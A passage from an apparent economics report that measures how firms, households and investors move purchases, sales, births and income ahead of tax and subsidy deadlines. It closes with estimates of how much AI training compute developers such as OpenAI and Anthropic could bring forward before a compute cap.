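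In their model, firms keep ordering until one more item costs as much, after the subsidy, as it is worth to them. A short subsidy hardly changes what long-lived equipment is worth, so if the subsidy is 1% of the price, firms keep ordering until the cost before the subsidy has risen by about 1%. Costs may rise because manufacturers charge more as orders pile up, or because installing so much at once disrupts the buyer's own business. The size of the rush depends on how quickly costs rise, which economists describe with the elasticity of supply. If that elasticity is 10, a 1% rise in cost goes with 10% more equipment.

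The prediction is less accurate for equipment that wears out quickly and for subsidies that last a long time. House and Shapiro's calculations imply that, when the elasticity of supply is 10, a 1% subsidy initially increases purchases by the following amounts.

| Value the equipment loses each year | Subsidy lasts 6 months | 1 year | 3 years | Permanent subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 9.5% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
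| 10% | 9.1% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 8.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

As with capital gains, people respond more to a temporary change than to a permanent one. For the longest-lived equipment, a one-year subsidy has about twice the initial effect of a permanent subsidy of the same size.

The model also predicts that purchases will return to normal when the subsidy ends, without falling below normal. Firms buy less later, but they spread the reduction over many years. If a railway replaces 2% of its bridges in a normal year and doubles that for one year, it still has 96% of them left to replace. The absence of a slump is therefore weak evidence that the extra purchases were additional rather than moved forward from later years.

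### What American firms bought from 2002 to 2004

A firm usually has to spread the tax deduction for a new machine over several years. In March 2002 an American law let firms deduct 30% of the cost immediately, and in May 2003 another raised this to 50%. The tax break, called bonus depreciation, expired at the end of 2004.

Firms would have received these deductions eventually, so the only benefit was getting them sooner. That was worth more for equipment with a long write-off period. At an interest rate of 5%, the 50% bonus cut the cost of computers and vehicles, which firms write off over five years, by 1.3%. It cut the cost of railway structures and other property with a 20-year period by 4.8%. Office buildings, with a 39-year period, did not qualify.

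House and Shapiro used these differences to separate the effect of the tax break from the state of the economy. They took quarterly data on 36 types of equipment and buildings, forecast purchases of each type from the pattern up to 2000, and compared the forecasts with what firms bought. Purchases of the long-lived types that qualified rose sharply, while those of computers and vehicles, which gained little from the tax break, rose less.

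They estimated an elasticity of supply between 6 and 14, so a 4.8% subsidy would raise purchases by about 29% to 67%. If that response lasted throughout both stages of the tax break, firms bought roughly 8 to 18 months' worth of extra 20-year property over 33 months. The same calculation gives 2 to 5 months for computers and vehicles, but that estimate is probably too high because these assets wear out quickly. A separate tax break for small businesses, which Congress expanded in 2003, may also have inflated the estimates.

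Prices showed no clear response, though in theory the full cost of the most heavily subsidized equipment should have risen by nearly 5%. Some of that increase may have been disruption inside the buying firms, which does not appear in market prices. The data are also too noisy to show whether prices rose, because forecasts of individual prices were typically off by 10% to 20%.

Firms started buying before the tax break was law. The House of Representatives passed a version in October 2001 that covered purchases after 11 September, and the final law kept that date. A firm that bought equipment in December 2001 would therefore miss the tax break only if the bill failed, which looked unlikely.

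The end of the tax break is much harder to see in the data. Firms generally had to put equipment into service by the end of 2004, so a project that took more than a year to build would miss the deadline if it began in 2004. In one version of the estimates, the effect of the tax break peaked well before the deadline. Congress also gave some slow-to-build equipment an extra year, which made the end even harder to see.

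### Refrigerators, toilet paper and restaurant meals in Japan

Japan raised its sales tax from 3% to 5% on 1 April 1997. A refrigerator with a pre-tax price of ¥100,000 cost ¥103,000 in March and ¥105,000 in April, so buying early saved a little under 2%.

Cashin and Unayama (2011), in *The Intertemporal Substitution and Income Effects of a VAT Rate Increase*, used a monthly survey of about 8,000 households to estimate how much spending households moved ahead of the increase. Spending on taxed goods and services was 0.61% above normal in January, 3.24% in February and 8.85% in March. The excess over the three months totaled about 0.13 months of normal spending, or ¥30,231 (about $300) for the average household. Parliament had set a provisional date for the increase in 1994 and confirmed it in June 1996, but spending did not respond until the government made the final decision in December.

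Cashin (2017), in *The Household Expenditure Response to a Consumption Tax Rate Increase*, studied the same tax rise using records of individual households. He sorted their spending into three groups by how long the goods last: durables, such as furniture, appliances and clothing; storables, such as detergent and noodles, which keep for a while but get used up; and fresh food and services, such as taxi rides and restaurant meals.

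| Type of spending | Excess before the tax rise | Months of normal spending moved | Shortfall in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durables | 8% in February, 23% in March | 0.31 | 13% |
| Storables | 9% in March | 0.09 | 7% |
| Fresh food and services | 1.5% in March | 0.015 | None clear |

Spending on storables had mostly recovered by May or soon after, and spending on durables returned to normal within a few months, as we would expect if households had mainly changed when they shopped. But no matching fall followed the small rise in spending on fresh food and services. Cashin thinks people may spend a little more on other things when they are buying durables.

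The differences within each group fit the same explanation. Households stocked up more on toilet paper and detergent than on food and drink, which do not keep as long once opened. Among durables, spending rose most on furniture and household appliances. Spending on appliances dipped again in July, mainly because people bought fewer air conditioners. Some had apparently bought theirs in March for the summer.

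Cars were the exception, with almost no increase. Cashin suggests that getting rid of the old car may be too much trouble for such a small saving.

Households with below-average incomes responded about as much as richer ones, so a shortage of cash does not seem to explain the small shift. More likely, families have little use for a second refrigerator and limited room to store toilet paper. Cashin's model matched the data only with substantial costs for buying durables early and for storing extra goods. It also came close to predicting how spending changed around New Zealand's 1989 sales tax rise from 10% to 12.5%.

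Shops do not seem to have captured the tax saving by charging more for durables during the rush. House and Shapiro's theory suggests that shops could raise durable prices before the deadline and cut them afterwards, but Cashin and Unayama found that these prices rose by 1.4% in March and a further 3.2% in April.

### Cars before the 2025 tariffs

In 2025, American car buyers had more to gain from buying early, because they expected new tariffs to raise prices. Calculated Risk's *Light Vehicle Sales Increased to 16.4 Million SAAR in September* (2025) reports that buyers rushed to beat the tariffs in March and April, when cars and light trucks sold at an annual rate of more than 17 million. Sales were then weak in May and June.

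The rate in September 2024 was about 15.8 million. If that rate was normal, buyers moved at least 0.15 months of purchases into March and April. This is similar to the shift in total household spending in Japan, but much larger than the shift in Japanese households' car purchases.

A tariff applies when goods enter the country, so dealers can sell cars that arrived before it took effect without paying it. Existing stock probably helped keep sales high in April. Importers of all kinds of goods also had a reason to ship early, if they could find suppliers, ships and warehouse space. Car sales do not measure these early imports, because a car can sit in storage for months before anyone buys it.

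### Electric cars before the credit ended

The United States also offered buyers of new electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500. It was due to last until 2033, according to Canary Media (2025), but a law enacted on 4 July 2025 ended it on 30 September. Buyers had less than three months to use a credit worth up to 15% of the price of a $50,000 car.

Cox Automotive (2025), a car-market research company, estimates that Americans bought 438,487 electric cars in the third quarter, 40.7% more than in the second quarter and 29.6% more than a year earlier. The excess was about 127,000 cars, or 1.2 months of normal sales, if the second quarter was normal, and about 100,000 cars, or 0.9 months, if the year-earlier quarter was.

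The rush was strongest just before the deadline. Sales of battery-powered cars fell from 147,801 in September to 74,897 in October, according to Argonne National Laboratory's monthly figures, quoted in CleanTechnica's *US Plugin Vehicle Sales Dropped 27% Year Over Year In October* (2025).

Buyers could only choose from the cars that dealers had or could quickly get. CarPro's *EV Sales Surged in September* (2025) reports that brands with plenty of stock gained the most, and that Chevrolet, Ford, Hyundai and Volvo doubled or nearly doubled their sales from a year earlier. Manufacturers then cut supply because they expected a slump, so part of October's fall in sales may reflect a smaller choice of cars.

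Cox Automotive (2026) reports that sales for the whole fourth quarter were 234,000, 36% lower than a year before. Some of that drop was the reversal, and some was the lasting effect of a higher price. Kelley Blue Book (2026) estimates that sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 216,399, still 27% lower than a year before, whereas they should soon have recovered if the whole drop had been reversal.

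Later figures allow a rough attempt to separate the two effects. Sales reached 262,649 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026). That was the best quarter in a year, but about 22% below the third quarter of 2024, before the rush. If losing the credit permanently reduced sales by 22%, then without any reversal Americans would have bought about 284,000 electric cars in the last quarter of 2025 and 230,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Actual sales over the two quarters were about 64,000 lower, a little under two-thirds of the smaller estimate of the excess.

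The remaining early buyers might otherwise have bought later in 2026, or might not have bought at all without the credit. New models and changes in the wider car market could easily alter this calculation. Annual totals would have been even less informative because the rush and the slump nearly cancelled out, leaving 2025 sales just short of the 1.30 million sold in 2024.

### Wind and solar projects that only had to start

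The law that ended the car credit also shortened the tax credits for wind and solar power. Developers could keep the credit by starting construction before 5 July 2026, even if they finished years later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *IRS Makes It More Difficult for Solar and Wind Facilities to Qualify* (2025) explains that developers also had to make continuous efforts to complete the project. The IRS presumes they did if the project enters service within four years after the year construction began.

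Developers therefore faced several deadlines. The dates below come from Davis Wright Tremaine, Norton Rose Fulbright's *The One Big Beautiful Bill's (OBBB) Energy Tax Credit Timeline* (2025), and The Tax Adviser's *Navigating safe harbor rules for solar and wind Sec. 48E facilities*.

| Deadline | What a developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before 2 September 2025 | Start a larger project by spending 5% of its cost |
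| End of 2025 | Start construction to avoid new limits on Chinese content |
| 4 July 2026 | Start construction to avoid the 2027 completion deadline |
| End of 2027 | Finish any project that started after 4 July 2026 |
| End of 2030 | Finish a project that started in the first half of 2026, to benefit from the four-year presumption |

A great deal of money therefore depended on what counted as a "start". Under the older rules, a developer could qualify either by doing significant physical work or by spending 5% of the project's total cost. In August 2025 the government withdrew the 5% option for wind projects and all but the smallest solar projects. Beveridge & Diamond's *A Race to Begin* notes that developers who met either test before 2 September could still rely on the older rules.

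After that date, most developers had to do physical work. Digging the foundations for a wind turbine counts, for example, but designing the project or getting permits does not. The guidance set no minimum amount or cost. According to Utility Dive, the test is based on the nature of the work, so a small amount can be enough if it is significant.

If projects only have to be started by the deadline, a developer can protect many more than it could finish. Suppose a developer has $50 million to spend before the deadline, and each solar farm costs $100 million. That would not pay for even one complete farm, but under the old 5% rule it was enough to start ten, at $5 million each. The physical work test could require even less money per farm, though the developer would need land, permits and workers at every site.

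The reward was also much larger than in the earlier cases. An interviewee in PV Tech's *The race is on for US solar developers to reach safe harbour* says the credits can return 6% to 50% of a project's capital cost, and that many projects would not be viable without them. So some of the projects that developers rushed to start might never have gone ahead under the new rules.

The months measure gives very different results for starts and completions. A developer that normally starts and finishes one solar farm a year might start four in early 2026, then finish one a year from 2027 to 2030. It would have moved 36 months of normal starts forward, but no completions. Counting projects started before the deadline would show a very large rush, even though the amount of new solar power added each year might barely change.

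Construction starts can also overstate what developers eventually build. A developer can keep the credit available by working on a small part of a project, but it still has to raise the rest of the money, connect to the grid and keep building. If electricity prices fall or a lender withdraws, the developer may abandon the project and lose only what it has spent so far.

The slump may come long after the deadline. PV Tech's interviewees expect the projects that started in time to keep builders busy through 2030, and see a risk of a sharp drop afterwards. Developers that missed the deadline could still qualify by finishing before the end of 2027, which favours rooftop systems and other small, quick projects. A deadline for starting work lets slow projects qualify until the last day, whereas bonus depreciation generally required equipment to be in service by the end of 2004, which shut out slow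 projects well before the tax break expired.

### Births and the Australian baby bonus

Pregnancy takes about nine months, and parents can do little to change that. On 11 May 2004 the Australian government announced a payment of A$3,000 for every child born on or after 1 July. Parents of children born earlier would get about A$700, according to The Independent. This gave parents an incentive to delay a birth rather than bring it forward.

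Gans and Leigh (*Born on the first of July*, 2009) used daily birth records to study how parents responded. The announcement came only seven weeks before the payment began, so every baby due around 1 July had already been conceived. Any jump in births on that date had to come from a change in timing, not from people deciding to have more children.

Money Management's *Study finds tax benefits delay births and deaths* reports that births rose from 490 on 30 June, one of the quietest days of the year, to 978 on 1 July, the busiest day in 30 years of records. Another 902 babies were born on 2 July.

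Gans and Leigh estimated that parents moved more than 1,000 births. About 700 moved by up to a week and about 300 by longer, according to Reuters' *Pregnant pause as Aussie mums wait for baby bonus* (2006). Australia had roughly 250,000 births a year at the time, so the total shift equaled about 0.05 months, or a day and a half, of normal births. That is far less than one would guess from the daily figures, because most births could not move across the deadline.

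Planned Caesareans were the easiest births to move, since parents and doctors already had to choose a date. But operating theatres and staff were limited, and The Independent reported in advance that several hospitals had no room left for them on 1 and 2 July. A mother due in early June could not realistically delay the birth until July to get the money.

A longer window would have given parents time to respond by having additional children. *Future of Bonus Babies* (2026) puts the first births that could have resulted from conceptions after the announcement at around February 2005. It cites earlier research by Akyol and Vergili, who found that the payment increased births, mostly among mothers with little or no taxable income. Timing distinguishes the two responses, since the births that parents postponed in 2004 appeared within weeks and the additional ones took at least another seven months.

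## How soon people move: rumour, announcement and deadline

Some people act on a rumour, before the government has announced anything, while others wait until shortly before an announced change takes effect. This matters because governments can stop people from acting after an announcement but have much less control over what people do before one.

### Selling on rumour in 2024

On 30 October 2024 Britain raised its main capital gains tax rates from 10% to 18% for people on ordinary incomes and from 20% to 24% for people on higher incomes. HMRC's *Changes to the rates of Capital Gains Tax* confirms that the new rates applied to sales from that day, so anyone who sold early to avoid them acted on expectation alone.

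Many investors expected a larger tax rise than the one that came. The law firm Travers Smith's briefing *Autumn Budget 2024* (2024) describes widespread speculation about sweeping changes. According to London Loves Business' *Capital gains tax receipts soar 69% in January 2026* (2026), some Labour MPs wanted to tax gains like income, at a top rate of 45%. By the earlier formula for uncertain changes, even a one-in-four chance of a 45% rate was a stronger reason to sell than a certain rise to 24%.

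Calastone's network carries more than 85% of British fund trades, and its daily order data show when people sold. *Chancellor’s tax grab spurs record outflows from equity funds* (Glyn) reports that orders to sell equity funds rose by 36% in October to a record £17.0 billion, about £4.5 billion more than in September. The excess over normal sales was probably larger, because some investors had already started selling in September. *Investors ditched funds ahead of capital gains tax changes* (Caldwell, 2024) reports that £3.2 billion left funds that month, after three months of inflows. On Budget day, sell orders fell by 40% from the day before.

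Most of the sellers seem to have kept investing in shares. Buying also rose by 20% in October. Browning (2024) reports in *Record-high equity fund inflows follow pre-Budget raid* that a net £3.06 billion flowed into equity funds in November, more than the £2.71 billion that had left in October.

Tax returns point to a much larger shift, though rumour does not explain all of it. *Wealthy investors drive record £24.2bn Capital Gains Tax bill* (Pollitt, 2026) reports that people declared £127 billion of gains for 2024–25, 82% more than the year before. The excess is £57 billion, or nearly ten months of gains at the 2023–24 level. But that level was low, as *What the latest CGT revenue data reveals* (Hollands, 2025) shows that gains had fallen by 19% that year. Measured against the £80.6 billion that HMRC's *Capital Gains Tax commentary* (2024) gives for 2022–23, the excess is about seven months.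 The estimate for the American rush of 1986 is also seven to ten months.

Financial Planning Today's *CGT receipts spike 89% as payer numbers hit all time high* lists several causes that HMRC named besides speculation. The higher rates increased the tax due on sales after the Budget. Business owners also sold early because the government had announced a later increase for them. A third cause was a cut in the tax-free allowance for gains, from £6,000 to £3,000. *Tax experts warn record CGT receipts could ‘leave hole in fiscal plan’* (Brearley, 2026) links this cut to a 45% rise in the number of taxpayers, to 584,000.

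However, the smaller allowance can explain very little of the rise in gains. It brought in people with gains between £3,000 and £6,000, so even if it accounted for all of the roughly 181,000 extra taxpayers, they would have added at most £1.1 billion to total gains. People with gains of £5 million or more mattered far more. They were less than 1% of those who paid the tax but owed 45% of it.

Before any of these returns came in, the OBR's *Costing of changes to the main, BADR and IR rates* (2025) assumed that selling ahead of the Budget had added around £2 billion to receipts for 2024–25. At a 20% rate, that is the tax on about £10 billion of gains, or less than two months' worth.

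That estimate now looks low. Most people pay capital gains tax in the financial year after the sale, so much of the tax on 2024–25 gains arrived in January 2026, when receipts were nearly £17 billion, 69% higher than a year before. Landlord Today's *Capital Gains Tax soars as more property sellers drawn in* (2026) puts receipts for the whole of 2025–26 at just under £24.3 billion. In November 2025, the OBR (2025) was still forecasting only £20.3 billion. Business owners who sold after the Budget probably account for some of the difference, and rising share prices may too.

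Rumour may also have brought forward sales that the Budget did not affect. Knight Frank's *A £24bn CGT haul presents a taxing dilemma* reports that tax on property gains fell by about 14% in 2025–26, and suggests that owners had sold early because of the Budget and a later change in stamp duty, the tax on buying property. But the October 2024 Budget left the capital gains rates on homes unchanged, so landlords who sold beforehand to avoid a higher rate saved no tax by doing so.

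Advisers quoted by Brearley warn that the record receipts may leave a gap in later years. Official forecasters do not expect a slump in receipts. Actuarial Post's *OBR substantially ups CGT predictions alongside Budget 2026* (2026) reports a forecast of £26 billion for 2026–27. But higher rates would support receipts even if people sold less, so the forecast does not rule out a reversal in sales.

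### When the expected rise does not come

British investors took money out of equity funds before the next Budget too, but this time the main rates stayed the same. The table uses Calastone's figures for the last three Budgets.

| Budget | Net withdrawals from equity funds | Main capital gains tax rates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2024 | £2.71 billion in October | Rose the same day |
| 26 November 2025 | £3.63 billion in October, £3.02 billion in November | No change |
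| 28 October 2026 | £1.0 billion in October | No change |

Glyn reports in *Budget fears spur record exodus from equity funds* that investors made net withdrawals on all but one of the days in November 2025 before the Budget, and stopped on Budget day. The sudden stop suggests that the Budget was a large part of the reason. But investors were also worried about limits on lump-sum pension withdrawals and about high share prices, and Glyn admits that these motives are hard to separate.

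MoneyAge's *One in eight retail investors withdraw investments ahead of Budget* reports a poll from the same period, in which 12% of 1,000 British investors said they had withdrawn money since the start of October. Only 32% of those who had withdrawn money, or about 4% of everyone polled, mentioned Budget rumours. More of them mentioned needing cash or worrying about the market.

Rumours of a rise returned in 2026. On 15 October, Investment Week's *Third of wealthy investors have sold or plan to sell* (2026) reported a survey by the investment firm Wealth Club, in which nearly one in three wealthy investors had sold investments or planned to before the Budget. Two weeks later the Chancellor, John Healey, left the headline rates unchanged, as Professional Adviser's *Budget 26* (2026) reports.

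Fund trading shows no sign of a rush that autumn. Funds took in £1.2 billion in September, and Investment Week's *Budget speculation had little impact on £1.2bn September fund inflows* (2026) reports that the rumours made little difference. Grice (2026), in *Investors turn away from equity funds as UK continues to suffer outflows*, reports that sell orders fell by 0.3% in October and that money left equity funds because fewer people were buying.

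The survey and the trading data could both be right. Wealthy people own private businesses, property and individual shares, none of which appear in Calastone's figures. The survey also included people who only planned to sell, and it counted someone who sold £1,000 of shares the same as someone who sold a company. It is good evidence that the rumour had reached wealthy investors and that many took it seriously, but it cannot show how much they sold, how many carried out their plans, or who would have sold anyway.

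In a survey after the 2024 Budget, reported in Actuarial Post's *CGT changes prompts DIY investors to reorganise investments*, 14% of investors said they had sold early and were pleased, and another 10% said they had sold early and regretted it. The total of 24% is lower than the 2026 survey's figure of nearly a third, even though the rush is obvious in 2024 trading data and tax returns and fund trading was quiet in 2026. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but the contrast is a reason not to convert such percentages into months of activity.

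In 2010, American companies had also paid a burst of special dividends ahead of an expected tax rise, which Congress then postponed. Far fewer of them moved regular dividends forward than in 2012, when part of the rise was already law. Expectation alone can therefore cause a rush, but probably a smaller one than a change people are sure of. Studies of tax rises that took effect miss some of the shifting, because people also rush to beat rises that never happen.

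### Why most people act late

Once a change has a firm date, most people who can act quickly wait until shortly before it. Monthly figures for three of the cases described earlier show how much of the shift came in the final month.

| Case | Length of window | What people moved | Share in the last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| American dividends, 2012 | Eight weeks from the election | Extra dividend income, November and December | 92% |
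| Japanese sales tax, 1997 | Over three months from the final decision | Extra household spending, January to March | 70% |
| Danish pay, 2009 | Seven months from the law | Pay held back, November and December | About 60% |

The dividend figure partly reflects habit, because companies usually pay most of their special dividends in December. The Danish case is the most informative about long windows. Employers could have started holding back pay in the summer, but they hardly did so until November, five months into the window.

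What happens over a full year is less clear. High earners had almost a year's notice of Britain's 50% income tax rate, but annual tax returns do not show in which months they took the extra income. Employers also held back pay before the 2013 cut, much of it from the end of the tax year. This fits the same pattern but does not show what share was held back in each month.

Australia may soon provide better evidence. Andersen's *Sell, or Hold?* explains that the 2026–27 federal Budget will replace the 50% discount on taxable capital gains from 1 July 2027 and set a minimum tax of 30% on gains. If investors there behave like those in the table, most of the early selling will come in the last weeks before that date.

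People usually lose little by waiting, since the old rate applies until the deadline and selling shares or paying a dividend takes days or weeks at most. Waiting also lets them change their plans if the bill fails, the share price moves or they need the money for something else. American share sales peaked in December 1986, which fits this explanation.

Someone selling a business has to start earlier than a shareholder does. If finding a buyer and agreeing a contract takes four months, the owner has to start at least four months before the deadline. A rumour can therefore be more useful to the owner, because it gives them time to prepare.

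Britain's October 2024 Budget gave business owners about five months to sell before their tax rate rose. Business Asset Disposal Relief let them pay 10% on up to £1 million of lifetime gains. The Budget raised that rate to 14% from April 2025 and 18% from April 2026. An owner with a £1 million gain who sold before the first increase would pay £40,000 less tax than one who sold in the following year, and £80,000 less than one who sold after the second increase.

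Many owners sold in time. Pollitt reports that the number of people using the relief rose by 45% in 2024–25, from 42,000 to 61,000, and that HMRC attributed part of the increase to the announcement. Some had probably begun looking for a buyer earlier, because the government was widely expected to abolish the relief altogether.

When the OBR estimated the cost of the Budget, it assumed that this rush would make gains qualifying for the relief 60% higher than otherwise in 2024–25, an increase equal to about seven months of normal gains. It assumed that they would then be 15% lower in 2025–26, 30% lower in 2026–27 and 5% lower in each of the next three years. These reductions also add up to 60%, so the OBR treated the rush purely as a change in timing. (It made a separate allowance for lasting changes in behaviour.) The first reduction is smaller than the second because owners could still sell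 at 14% in 2025–26 to avoid 18% the year after.

The October 2026 Budget has given owners another window of about five months before a tax rise. From April 2027, the lifetime limit on the relief will fall from £1 million to £500,000. An owner with a £1 million gain who has used none of the limit can pay 18% on the whole gain now, but would later pay 24% on half of it, or £30,000 more. Some founders would do better to wait, because a new relief in the same Budget will let founders of qualifying "high-growth, innovative" companies pay only 10% on up to £10 million of gains from 6 April 2027.

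### How governments close the window

The simplest way to stop people from acting after an announcement is to apply the new rule immediately, as Britain did with the main rates in October 2024. CMS's *Autumn Budget 2024* (2024), another law firm's briefing, notes that detailed anti-forestalling rules came with the increases. Without them, a seller could have signed a contract before the Budget, completed the deal months later and still paid the old rate, because British law generally dates a sale from the contract.

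Applying new rates on the day of the Budget did not prevent sales in the weeks before it. A Chancellor cannot easily avoid giving people that time, because the date is public long in advance. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) explains that the government must give its forecasters at least ten weeks' notice of a Budget. In 2026 the government announced the date on 31 July, almost thirteen weeks ahead. Investors then know the last day they can be sure of the old rates, even if they don't know whether the rates will change.

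Changing a rate in the middle of a tax year also causes practical problems. British capital gains tax rates usually apply for a whole year, and HMRC's online tax return could not handle the change properly. *Do you have capital gains*, from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), warned that some people might underpay by mistake.

A government that needs a long window can instead limit what people do during it. In April 2009 Britain announced that it would cut tax relief on pension contributions for people with incomes above £150,000 from April 2011. High earners would have had two years to put large sums into their pensions. *2009 Budget summary* (Laing, 2009) describes temporary rules that took effect on the day of the announcement. Anyone with an income of at least £150,000 who departed from their normal pattern of contributions and paid in more than £20,000 a year would get only the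 basic 20% rate of relief on the excess.

Suppose a lawyer earning £200,000 a year normally paid £30,000 into a pension and raised this to £100,000 in 2009–10. The usual £30,000 still qualified for relief at 40%, but the extra £70,000 got only 20%, so the lawyer lost £14,000 of relief. Someone who normally paid in £5,000 could still raise it to £20,000 without losing any relief. The rules therefore removed most of the reward for large, unusual payments, while protecting regular savers and leaving room for smaller increases. They came too late to affect anyone who had acted on earlier rumours. Laing notes that people had expected a cut in pension relief before the government's previous statement, in November 2008. It is uncertain how much the rules reduced pension payments, because that depends on what people would have paid in without them.

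The pension rules did not cover other kinds of income, so high earners could still take dividends early from companies they controlled. Many did so before the 50% income tax rate announced in the same Budget took effect.

Britain also tried to tax early paperwork differently from early purchases. It had cut VAT, its sales tax, to 15% until the end of 2009. Without special rules, a supplier could have invoiced a customer in December, at the lower rate, for work it would do in March. Laing explains that the government imposed an extra 2.5% charge on some of these arrangements if the customer could not reclaim all the VAT. The charge applied, for example, if the supplier and customer were connected, or if payment was not due for at least six months. It also covered prepayments of more than £100,000 that were not normal commercial practice. A family could still avoid the increase by buying a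 sofa in December or paying a builder a modest sum in advance.

Backdating a tax rise can stop people from avoiding it by taking income between its proposal and its passage. Congress raised the top American income tax rate in August 1993 but applied the rise to income from 1 January, so taking a bonus that spring, before the vote, saved no tax. The law still didn't cover income from stock options that executives exercised in late 1992, after the election of Bill Clinton, who had promised to raise taxes on the rich. Backdating the rise to the election would have caught some of that income, but it would also have taxed people at rates Congress had not yet debated.

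## What limits how much AI training can be moved forward

Training an AI model ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months. A developer that hears of a compute cap six months ahead can train only with the chips it already has and any it can add in time. Like a factory's output in the short run, the training it does before the cap can't exceed what those chips can handle in six months.

### The terms a company can change

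A final training run is the run that produces a finished model, as distinct from the experiments and data generation that come before it. The amount of final training a company can do before a deadline is:

training compute before the deadline = chips × peak speed × utilization × time × share given to final training runs

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can in theory perform each second. Utilization is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

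| Term | How soon a company can change it | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Share given to final runs | Days or weeks | Take chips away from experiments or customers |
| Utilization | Months | Improve the software that coordinates the chips |
| Peak speed | Months, or years for new chips | Calculate with less precise numbers, or replace the chips |
| Chips | Weeks or months to rent, years to build | Outbid other users, or build data centres |
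| Time | Never | The government sets the deadline |

The share is the term a company can change fastest, and probably by the most.

### Six months of OpenAI's chips

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, with a likely range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The estimate starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that OpenAI disclosed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a second estimate of 1.64 million, based on OpenAI's reported spending.

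In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference. Most of the research half did not go to final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs.

Suppose OpenAI's chips run for six months at 30% utilization, using the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training:

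1.74 million chips × 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second × 0.30 × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 8×10^27 FLOP

| Chips working on final runs | FLOP in six months | Multiple of normal |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the research chips, the normal share | 4×10^26 | 1 |
| All the research chips | 4×10^27 | 10 |
| All chips, including those that serve customers | 8×10^27 | 20 |

At the normal share, OpenAI could not complete one training run of 10^27 FLOP, the loosest of the proposed caps. If it used all its research chips, it could complete four.

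These figures cover different periods. The chip count is for the end of 2025, the split between research and inference is for all of 2025, and the share for final runs is for 2024. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments usually use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for more than 10% of operations. The tenfold multiple can still hold if the chips moved to final runs cost about the same and work as efficiently as those already there, because it depends on the number of chips moved.

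The totals are less certain than the multiples. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15% to 35% for the first and usually largest phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. They assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. All three totals would halve at 15% utilization and double if the company trained entirely with 8-bit numbers, which chips process about twice as fast.

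OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it quadrupled again in 2026, it is now about four times what it was at the end of 2025. This growth would have happened without a cap, so the extra training it allows is not part of a rush to train before the cap.

Growth in the number of chips also reduces how many months of training a tenfold increase brings forward. With a fixed number of chips, ten times the normal output for six months is an excess of 54 months of normal activity, far more than people moved in any of the tax cases. If the fleet keeps quadrupling every year, the same rush would produce only as much final training as the company would otherwise have done in about 21 months, so it would bring forward about 15 months of future training.

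### What company filings add

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published more recent figures when it filed to go public in October 2026. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and less than a third to serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI had estimated $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion, or about 40%, for serving customers.

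Cutting off customers would therefore free up a smaller share of compute at Anthropic than at OpenAI. If customers use a third of Anthropic's compute and final runs use a tenth of the rest, moving every chip to final runs would give those runs 15 times as much compute.

Two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, also disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. The last two columns below show how much each company could increase its final training by reassigning chips.

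| Company | Final runs' share of research compute | Research share of all compute | Using all research chips | Using customers' chips too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | About 50% | 10 times | 21 times |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 95% | 8 times | 9 times |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 79% | 4 times | 6 times |

The two shares for each company cover slightly different periods, and Denain and Wu had to estimate the size of some training runs. For example, MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are excluded. Even so, final runs used less than half of research compute at all three companies. The gain from no longer serving customers varies much more between companies, because Z.ai and MiniMax spent relatively little on serving them.

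### How big a final run needs to be

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable in the world, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and wrote that outside estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statement that many of the models used "considerably less" and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

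The next table shows how long training runs of different sizes would take if all of OpenAI's chips could work on one run, under the same assumptions as before.

| Size of run | On a tenth of the research chips | On all the research chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 11 hours | 1 hour |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4.5 days | 11 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45 days | 4.5 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 15 months | 45 days |

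The number of chips therefore matters more when the cap is higher. With a cap at 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI could complete about 40 runs of that size in six months without taking any chips from experiments or customers. It would probably run out of good ideas for new models before it ran out of chips. With a cap at 10^27, it would have to reassign a large share of its chips to complete one run above the limit.

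Kaplan's disclosure also suggests that final runs cost little compared with the rest of Anthropic's research. At 30% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, roughly the middle of the range Denain and Wu use, that costs about $190 million, or at most about 4% of what Anthropic spent on research compute in the first half of 2026. The company could have afforded much larger final runs, but it spent the money on other research. It presumably thought that research was worth more, so it might be reluctant to give it all up before a cap. Bigger models also cost more to serve.

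### Customers, revenue and rented chips

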